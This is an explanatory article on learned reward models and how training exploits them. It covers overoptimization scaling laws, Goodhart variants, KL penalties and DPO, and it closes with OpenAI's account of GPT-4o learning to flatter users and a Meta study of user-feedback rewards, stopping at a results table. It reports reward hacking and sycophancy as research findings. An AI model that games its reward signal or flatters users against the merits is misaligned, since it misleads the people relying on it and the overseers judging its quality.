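# Learned value models for open-ended tasks and how they get exploited

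## What a learned value model is and how training exploits it

A learned value model is a machine-learning model that takes a piece of work as input and returns a score predicting how good it is. AI developers use value models to train systems on tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a story, designing a web page or choosing a research question. Training adjusts a second model, the policy, so that its work scores higher. The policy can raise its score by producing better work or by producing work that the value model overrates. Researchers call the second exploitation or reward hacking.

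Many tasks don't need a learned value model, because a sum can be recalculated and a program can be run against tests. But an essay has no correct answer to check against, readable and unreadable code can pass the same tests, and a research idea may take years to prove itself. People can judge all of these, but they are slow and expensive, and training needs a huge number of judgments. The longest runs in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took 1,200 steps with at least 1,024 answers each, or more than a million answers in total. No team will pay people to read a million essays carefully, so people or a stronger model judge a sample, and a learned model extends those judgments to the rest. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek makes the same division in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its report on the model of that name, using rule-based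 checkers and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify and a learned model to score the others.

### Four forms of value model

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, without an explanation. Engineers usually build it by adding a small final layer to a language model. This layer turns the model's internal summary of the text into the score.

A judge is a language model prompted in ordinary language to grade an answer or pick the better of two. Liu and colleagues had their judge grade answers from 0 to 9. The reward was the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, so a judge split 60 to 40 between a 7 and an 8 yields a reward of 7.4. Judge prompts reflect the known weaknesses of judges. A widely used one, reprinted in Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, includes instructions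 to ignore the length of the answers, their order and the names of the assistants that wrote them.

A rubric grader splits the judgment into a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. An answer about a drug, for example, might have to state the dose and warn of one particular interaction. A judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), rubrics are attractive because they make implicit standards explicit. DeepSeek has replaced single-number reward models with rubric-guided evaluation, and it uses one network both to write the answers and to grade them, so that training improves both skills together. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the resulting scores as highly robust. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*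 that a policy and a value model that develop together can end up with the same blind spots.

The fourth form, the value function, scores unfinished work. In the strict sense of reinforcement learning, it predicts the final reward from a partial attempt. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained the appeal with a chess example in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. A player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong and can learn from it without finishing the game. Without a value function, a policy that works for hours on one task learns nothing until the result is graded. Sutskever thought that value functions did not yet play a prominent role, and that they would make training more efficient but would not make anything newly possible.

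A value function is a second learned estimate, which can be wrong in its own way. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested value functions on two sets of agent tasks, household chores in a text-based world and online shopping. They paused an attempt partway, sampled several next actions, played each one out several times to see how well it tended to end, and compared the results with the value function's ranking. The ranking was fairly good near the end of a task but close to chance far from the end, where early feedback would help most. Playing out many continuations gives a more dependable estimate but takes considerable computation, so *FOCUS* (2026) does this only at the intermediate points where it should most reduce the value function's error.

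A program can confirm whether a chore or shopping task ended in success. In an open-ended task, the final reward comes from a reward model, a judge or a rubric grader, so the value function predicts another model's score.

### Training on preference pairs

People find it easier to say which of two essays is better than to give either one a mark out of ten with any consistency. Most reward models therefore learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which an annotator preferred. The link between preferences and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

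$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Scores of 2 and 1 imply a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, that the annotator prefers the first answer. Scores of 102 and 101 also imply 73%, because only the difference counts. A difference of 3 implies 95%. During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator preferred the first answer and 1.31 if the annotator preferred the second. Reducing this penalty over many thousands of pairs raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones.

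A reward model's scores have no natural zero, so only the differences between them are meaningful. An answer that scores 8 would beat one that scores 7 in 73% of comparisons, but the 8 alone doesn't show that the answer is good. The model also learns whatever separates preferred from rejected answers in its data. If annotators tended to approve of an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, the model gives higher scores for those features, whether or not the annotators would defend that on reflection.

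### From a score to a better policy

The simplest way to use a score is best-of-n, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the value model scores them all, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the value model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make the words of high-scoring answers more likely. The two dominant algorithms are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO trains a value function alongside the policy to predict outcomes. The advantage is the actual outcome minus the predicted one. PPO makes choices with a positive advantage more likely, but caps how much a single update can gain by changing any one probability. GRPO doesn't use a value function, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes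 as expensive to train. Instead, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 get advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Every word in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so a good opening paragraph in a bad essay becomes less likely along with the rest.

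That bluntness is one reason to want value functions back. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary value functions did not reliably improve with size. Their error stayed much the same from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters and varied sharply between repeated runs. A version that reasons in writing before giving an estimate did better. The paper also argues that a value function resists exploitation in a way that a reward does not, because PPO subtracts the estimate from the reward as a baseline, and a baseline does not change, on average, which answers training favors. This is true when the value function serves only as a baseline. But PPO as commonly set up also uses the predicted value of the next step in place of part of the reward still to come, so the value function's errors do affect the policy. They affect it more directly if a system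 uses the value function to decide which unfinished attempts to continue.

Researchers measure how far all this has moved a policy by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the trained policy produces answer $y$, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the same probability for the starting model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of 0 nats. If every answer a policy produces is ten times as likely as it was under the starting model, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. The formula for best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 4.5 nats for n = 256. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the score to penalize moving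 away from the starting model.

KL divergence has limits as a measure of optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect. A policy can also drift in ways that don't affect quality, and a small, targeted change can alter its behavior a good deal while adding few nats. KL divergence works best for comparing stages of the same kind of training.

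### Ordinary error and exploitation

Every value model makes mistakes, most of which do limited harm. Distinguishing between two scores helps show when they do more. The proxy score is the one that training or selection optimizes. The reference score, which some papers call the "gold" score, comes from a better or independent source, such as careful human readers, and is not used in training.

Suppose first that the proxy score is an answer's true quality plus random noise, and that quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average, because noise accounts for the other point. Half of the apparent gain is still real, and Gao and colleagues prove that with this kind of noise, picking answers with higher scores always continues to raise true quality on average.

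Now suppose that the errors are rare and large. A value model ranks 99% of a policy's answers perfectly, and the true quality of those answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The other 1% are worthless but contain something that earns them the top score of 1, perhaps a confident closing paragraph on how well the essay meets its brief. Given two random answers, this value model picks the better one 98% of the time. But best-of-n selects a worthless answer whenever the n draws include one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^n$.

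| Answers drawn (n) | Chance that at least one fools the value model | Average proxy score of the chosen answer | Average true quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Selection helps up to about 16 draws because good answers turn up more often than fakes. Beyond that, the proxy score keeps rising while quality collapses. This is called overoptimization, and Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in quality in real language models. It is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The value model is just as accurate in the last row as in the first, but with more draws, the highest-scoring answer is more likely to be one that the model overrates.

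Under reinforcement learning, the share of fakes grows beyond 1%. If GRPO draws eight answers per prompt, about 8% of the groups will contain a fake. The fake gets the top score in its group and the largest advantage, so the policy learns to write that kind of answer a little more often. More groups then contain a fake, which reinforces the behavior further. Wang and colleagues describe the same drift, explaining that strong optimization moves the policy toward answers that were scarce in the value model's training data, where its scores are least trustworthy.

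Accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to optimize against, although developers usually report it. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, and point out that the pairs in a benchmark may look quite unlike what the policy writes during training. They also prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train the policy very slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to all the answers that the policy is likely to write.

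The evidence is mixed on whether a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test predicts how useful it is. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set of 1,865 prompts, found a correlation of 0.87 between the accuracy of 113 reward models and the quality of the answers each one picked out of 16. But picking from 16 answers is light optimization pressure, and quality in the table above is still near its peak at that point. When the same team trained policies by PPO with 17 of the reward models, middling and good ones gave similar results, and some of the top scorers hardly helped if they came from a different base model than the policy. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale similarly found that two kinds of judges with almost the same scores on a fixed test produced very different policies.

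Rare flaws are the hardest to catch with a test set. If a flaw affects one answer in 100,000, a test set of a few thousand answers will most likely contain no example of it. A training run of a million answers would include about ten examples even if the policy never changed, and the value model would reward the policy for each one.

### A standard misapplied and a standard with gaps

An answer can earn an undeserved score because the value model misapplies its standard or because the standard leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to tell these two causes apart for rubric graders. They had stronger judges mark the same answers against the same rubric. If the stronger judges refused a point the original judge had given, the original judge had misread the answer or the criterion. They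 then had strong judges compare answers without a rubric. If these judges preferred an answer that ranked lower even when strong judges applied the rubric, the rubric was at fault.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) contains an example of a bad standard. Its questions can't be answered from the available evidence, and an honest reply has to say so. For one question, a rubric written by a language model gave full credit on one criterion for answering "0.0%", on the reasoning that the probability must be zero if no trials exist. A judge that applies this rubric faithfully will reward a made-up number.

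The two faults need different fixes. A stronger judge will misread less, but it can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote down, and if a criterion is faulty, it will only give the wrong reward more consistently. The two faults are harder to tell apart in a reward model trained on preference pairs, because the standard exists only in the annotators' choices. If annotators preferred responses that told them they were right, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reward flattery, and testing it on more choices by the same people will show no error.

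## The 2022 experiment that measured overoptimization

The standard test for overoptimization comes from an experiment that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published in October 2022. Engineers had already seen quality fall when they trained too hard against a reward model, but nobody had traced the curve in detail. Doing so requires a reliable measure of quality at dozens of points, many of them only slightly apart, which would take a huge number of human comparisons. The OpenAI team used a second model to judge quality instead. The models in the experiment came from the GPT-3 family of 2020, and the largest had 6 billion parameters. The exact numbers are therefore a poor guide to current systems, though the experiment's design and the shape of the curve have held up better.

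### A model in the role of the human

A 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgment, and its output served as the reference score. OpenAI had trained it on human preferences to build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the reference model labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, producing 100,000 comparisons. The team held back a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The proxies were trained only on which answer was preferred, without access to the reference scores.

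The team then optimized against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the reference score throughout. Because the reference was a model, scoring another thousand answers took very little compute. The team shifted and scaled the scores so that the starting policy averages 0 and one unit is one standard deviation of the reference score.

One prompt in the experiment is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a proxy with 12 million parameters chose among 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a reference score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, it picked a description of a tornado as a swirling cloud full of sharp debris, which had a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a reference score of only −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, it picked a pothole, and the reference score rose to 0.55. Scores on single prompts fluctuate like this, and smooth curves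 appear only in averages over many prompts.

### Two formulas and their peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. Gao and colleagues found that the average reference score $R$ follows one formula under best-of-n and a slightly different one under reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

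The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between methods and can change with the proxy. Roughly, $a$ determines the early gain and $b$ the later loss.

The best-of-n curve is $ad - bd^2$, whose slope is $a - 2bd$. The slope reaches zero at $d = a/2b$, where the gain peaks at $a^2/4b$. The gain falls back to zero at $d = a/b$, twice the distance of the peak.

Under reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain is $a - b\log d - b$. The slope is zero when $\log d = a/b - 1$, so the gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where it equals $b\,e^{a/b-1}$. The gain returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks.

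Take best-of-n with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$. The KL formula for best-of-n converts each distance into a number of draws.

| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Answers drawn (n), approximate | Gain in reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

The curve is flat near its peak. Going from 150 draws to 1,400 adds only 0.05, so stopping well short of the peak loses little. With these coefficients, best-of-n would lose its entire gain only at 200 billion draws, which nobody makes in practice. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit. Without a penalty, KL divergence in the PPO runs grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas under best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n.

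The team found both formulas by trying out candidates and did not derive either from a theory. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. The team settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The new reference scores followed the predicted curve. The evidence for extrapolating the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. The team fitted it to the early part of each run and extrapolated to the rest, but they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula.

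They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. This makes the laws harder to use in practice, because the proxy score is usually all a developer can watch during training. Estimating $a$ and $b$ for a new system requires at least some reference scores.

### What moved the peak

Larger proxies helped. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, the coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. Under reinforcement learning, the team could use the same $a$ for all sizes, with only $b$ falling as the proxy grew. A small drop in $b$ has a large effect because $b$ appears in an exponent. With $a = 1$, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from about 7 nats to about 20 and raises the gain there from 1.4 to 1.8.

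More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size learned almost nothing, and their prediction penalty stayed near 0.693, the penalty for 50/50 guesses. Adding new comparisons helped much more than repeating old ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the penalty to 0.686, and four passes over the same 2,000 lowered it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

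The team also compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better, gained less from optimization and peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between its proxy score and its reference score was also nearly the same. This result is less intuitive, since a stronger policy might be expected to find a proxy's weaknesses sooner. However, two sizes are weak evidence for a trend, and both policies are tiny by 2026 standards.

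Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate what happens if developers keep collecting fresh labels and training a new reward model. Suppose the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new proxy for each, and the coefficients stay the same throughout. Each stage adds $(d/k)(a - b\log(d/k))$, and the $k$ stages together come to

$$d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

Retraining therefore adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gain. In the example with $b = 0.4$, four stages would more than double the gain at the peak. The team derived this result but did not test it, and it must fail for large $k$, because each stage then covers a short distance, where the formula does not hold.

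### Four ways a measure fails

Goodhart's law covers several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four.

Regressional Goodhart is selection for noise, and it affects every imperfect measure. In the earlier example, noise accounted for half of an apparent gain.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches a region where the old relation between score and quality no longer holds. Suppose the answers in the training data had at most 300 words, and the longer ones were better. A reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then write 3,000 words when 300 would be enough.

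Causal Goodhart can also involve length, but here the mistake is to act on a feature that accompanies quality without causing it. Perhaps length never improved an answer, and well-informed answers were longer only because they had more to report. Padding then raises the score without adding information.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs only when another agent with its own goal adapts to the measure. The usual example is a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, but warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

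The OpenAI team put most of the decline in their curves down to the extremal form. They reasoned partly by elimination, from their proof that independent, normally distributed noise shrinks a gain without reversing it. If the proxy score $\hat{X}$ is the sum of true quality $X$ and noise $Z$, both normal with mean zero, the expected quality of an answer with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

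The fraction is positive no matter how large the noise is, so expected quality rises in a straight line with the proxy score. But the measured curves turned down, so either the errors had a different distribution or another mechanism was involved.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that errors are normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same sum of quality and error under other distributions. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, score and quality become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring cases. Independent noise can therefore produce a falling curve if huge errors are common enough.

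### Why a KL penalty was no cure

The KL penalty did not reduce overoptimization in the 2022 experiment, although it is meant to keep the policy close to the kind of answers the reward model has seen. Gao and colleagues trained the same policy under penalties of various strengths and found that the reference score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, as stopping the run early would have done. At any given distance, the penalized policies had higher proxy scores but no better reference scores, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. The team suspected that the result was sensitive to training settings. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) reused the design with language-model judges in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* and got their best reference scores with the weakest penalty they tried.

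Theory also gives a reason for doubt. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that the starting policy produces an answer with an error of at least $t$ points with probability $1/t^2$. Errors of at least 10,000 points then occur once in 100 million answers. A policy that produces such answers once in a thousand raises its average score by about 10 points while moving only about 0.01 nats from the starting policy. The other 999 answers are unchanged, so the average quality hardly changes. If the probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, raising the score in the same way would move the policy about 10 nats, which the penalty could discourage.

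Real reward models seem to have light-tailed errors, which is the safer case. When Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of sampled texts with two open reward models, most of the score distributions looked close to normal and the remaining one was ambiguous. They also searched directly for strings with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats, and doing so would raise the average score by about 0.02 points. They prove that a KL penalty is enough when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and that true quality then keeps rising as the penalty loosens. But they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. If a reward model overrates long answers, for instance, its errors depend on length, which is connected with quality. They conclude that the KL penalty can't by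 itself explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

### Is a model a fair stand-in for people?

The main weakness of the design is that it measures quality only by the scores of one 6-billion-parameter reference model. On the riddle whose correct answer is a sponge, that model gave a higher score to a pothole. A policy that learned to raise the model's scores while serving human readers worse would count as a success. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup measures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also note that reward models may resemble one another in ways that a reward model and a person do not.

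Later researchers kept the design mainly because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to follow a training run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) gives this as the reason nearly all earlier work on the problem relies on synthetic settings. Researchers usually make the reference model much larger than the proxies. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the larger model is meant to imitate human preferences too complex for any finite network to capture.

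*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported a small version of this curve with real people, two years before the synthetic experiment. Researchers trained a range of policies to summarize Reddit posts, optimizing some much more heavily than others against the same reward model, and asked human labelers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. With enough optimization, labelers tended to dislike the summaries that the reward model scored highly.

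*AlpacaFarm* (2023) compares human labels with simulated ones. Its team trained reward models on three sets of preferences over the outputs of a 7-billion-parameter model. One set came from 16 crowdworkers, one from GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt, and one from a pool of 13 differently prompted simulated annotators whose choices the team flipped at random 25% of the time. In each case the same kind of annotator also judged the trained policies. With labels from humans or the noisy pool, the policies improved for a while and then got worse. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, they did not get worse, although that prompt agreed with the human majority about as often as another person did (65% against 66%).

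The three sources of labels differed in consistency. Inconsistency, measured by how often a label departs from the majority of repeated labels, was 0.35 for the crowdworkers, 0.43 for the noisy pool and 0.1 for the single GPT-4 prompt. The AlpacaFarm team hypothesizes that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which the policy can then exploit. In further tests, random label flips alone seemed enough to bring overoptimization back, and it was strongest when the flips were combined with varied annotators.

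Label noise can't be the whole explanation, because the labels in the 2022 experiment contained none and quality fell anyway. But the comparison shows that a simulated human can be accurate by the usual measure and still give a badly wrong estimate of where quality peaks. Anyone relying on the clean GPT-4 labels would have thought it safe to optimize for much longer than it was. The rise and fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured is therefore well supported, but the number of nats at which quality starts to fall must be measured again for each source of labels.

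### The same curve without a separate reward model

In 2023 many developers began to skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy straight from preference pairs. It treats the policy as its own reward model, with the implied score

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are again the current policy and the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how tightly training holds the two together. Training raises the implied score of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. With no separate proxy to query, there might seem to be nothing to exploit.

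Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat the human-written ones in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. Runs with a low $\beta$, which constrains the model only loosely, often peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data and then got worse.

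The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but don't show which of the two formulas is correct.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the answers that the training pairs don't cover. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the training data compares only the first two, with each winning once. DPO's loss is then lowest when the policy gives those two answers equal probability, assuming their probabilities started out equal. The policy can meet this condition by giving each of them 50%, or by giving each 1% and the third answer, which nobody has judged, 98%. Real datasets cover a tiny share of the possible answers, so training can shift probability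 onto unjudged text without increasing the loss.

Model size mattered more here than in the 2022 policy comparison. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model did so later and, under IPO, showed little or no decline. This is compatible with the 2022 result because under DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger proxy, and larger proxies had helped in 2022 as well.

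### The September 2026 re-examination

The 2022 experiment left a gap on data. More comparisons gave better results, but Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ the KL divergence allowed, in nats, the achievable gain in reference score grows in proportion to

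$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}.$$

The simplified argument assumes that the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. A divergence of $K$ nats lets a policy pick roughly the best of $e^K$ answers. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the data contain no information about the rest, so no method can do better than pick the best of those $2M$. The smaller of $e^K$ and $2M$ therefore determines the gain. The full version also includes the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt, which lowers the limit set by the data.

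The formula suggests that adding data improves results slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Doubling the ceiling requires quadrupling $\log M$, which means going from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion, for example. The formula also implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the dataset's size. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one only adds risk.

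The MIT team updated the 2022 design. The reference model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which yielded up to 300,000 comparisons. The team trained proxies on growing portions of these comparisons, then used the proxies to choose among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They applied best-of-n and a softer method called tilting, which reweights the answers by their proxy scores to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For each proxy, they recorded the highest reference score at any level of optimization.

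These peaks grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$ as predicted. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, this formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation between models, compared with 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for $M$. But $\log M$ without the square root accounted for 99.0%, so the results for that proxy are only weak evidence for the square root. The evidence was stronger for the two larger proxies. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

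The new formula differs most from the 2022 laws in that it predicts no decline. In the 2022 laws, the reference score eventually drops below its starting value and keeps falling, whereas in the new formula the gain levels off once $K$ passes $\log M$. The two results are compatible because the new formula describes the best result that a given dataset can support, while Gao and colleagues described what happens to a policy that keeps optimizing. The theory also assumes an ideal proxy, whose score for each answer is the best possible estimate of its quality given the comparisons. Such a proxy can misjudge unfamiliar answers but doesn't overrate them on average, so optimizing it harder never hurts. A trained network may overrate them, and Aouad and colleagues warn that exceeding the budget risks overoptimization.

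Their experiment also applied less optimization pressure than the original. Choosing among 8,192 answers amounts to about 8 nats, compared with 10 in the largest best-of-n test of 2022. Tilting also only reweights answers that the starting policy has already written, whereas PPO can move a policy toward new kinds of answers. The team proposes training actual policies and using human preferences as the next tests.

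## Two ChatGPT reward signals that went wrong: flattery and goblins

Twice within a year, OpenAI published an account of how training had given ChatGPT an unwanted habit. In April 2025, an update made the chatbot flatter its users. From November 2025, newer models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in answers about other subjects. OpenAI connected both habits to reward signals, the separate scores that it combines into one total during training. The accounts contain much less data than a laboratory experiment would, but they describe exploitation in a product with hundreds of millions of users, and the goblin account includes a simple test that also works on other value models.

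### An update that flattered users

OpenAI rewards its chat models for answers that are correct, helpful, safe and popular with users, among other things, and gives each signal a weight. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

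OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the merits). As an invented example, suppose a frank answer outscores a flattering one by 0.4 points, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.15. After any one change, the frank answer still leads by 0.25, but after all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.05 and training begins to favor it. Testing each change separately would miss the reversal. OpenAI has not given the real weights or described the primary signal, and it calls its diagnosis an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part".

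Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on skills such as math, coding and chat. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI's guidelines for model behavior already discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

OpenAI then gave the new version to a small group of users in an A/B test and compared their reactions with those of other users. Such tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and people seemed to like the new version. This was weak evidence of quality, because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up, and a model that learned to earn them through flattery would also do well in the test. The test came close to measuring the proxy score again, when OpenAI needed an independent reference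 score.

OpenAI got more independent evidence from experienced staff who test each new model by talking to it at length. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. Managers weighed those impressions against favorable numbers and launched the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how clearly testers warned about flattery. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may describe the same complaints, since lavish praise is also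 a matter of tone.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. Users complained almost at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a longer account on May 2.

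The previous version, from late March, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. If OpenAI introduced the thumbs signal only in April, that signal can't explain the earlier flattery. But OpenAI also described thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it shapes its models, so it is unclear how new the signal was. Repeating the training without the thumbs signal and comparing the two models could help show whether the signal contributed to the flattery, but OpenAI does not report such a test in its accounts.

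### A similar signal at Meta

Meta varied the weight of a similar signal, the heart reactions that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). About one answer in a thousand gets a heart. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a million answers to predict which would get hearts, and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy that differed only in the weight on hearts, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

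| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

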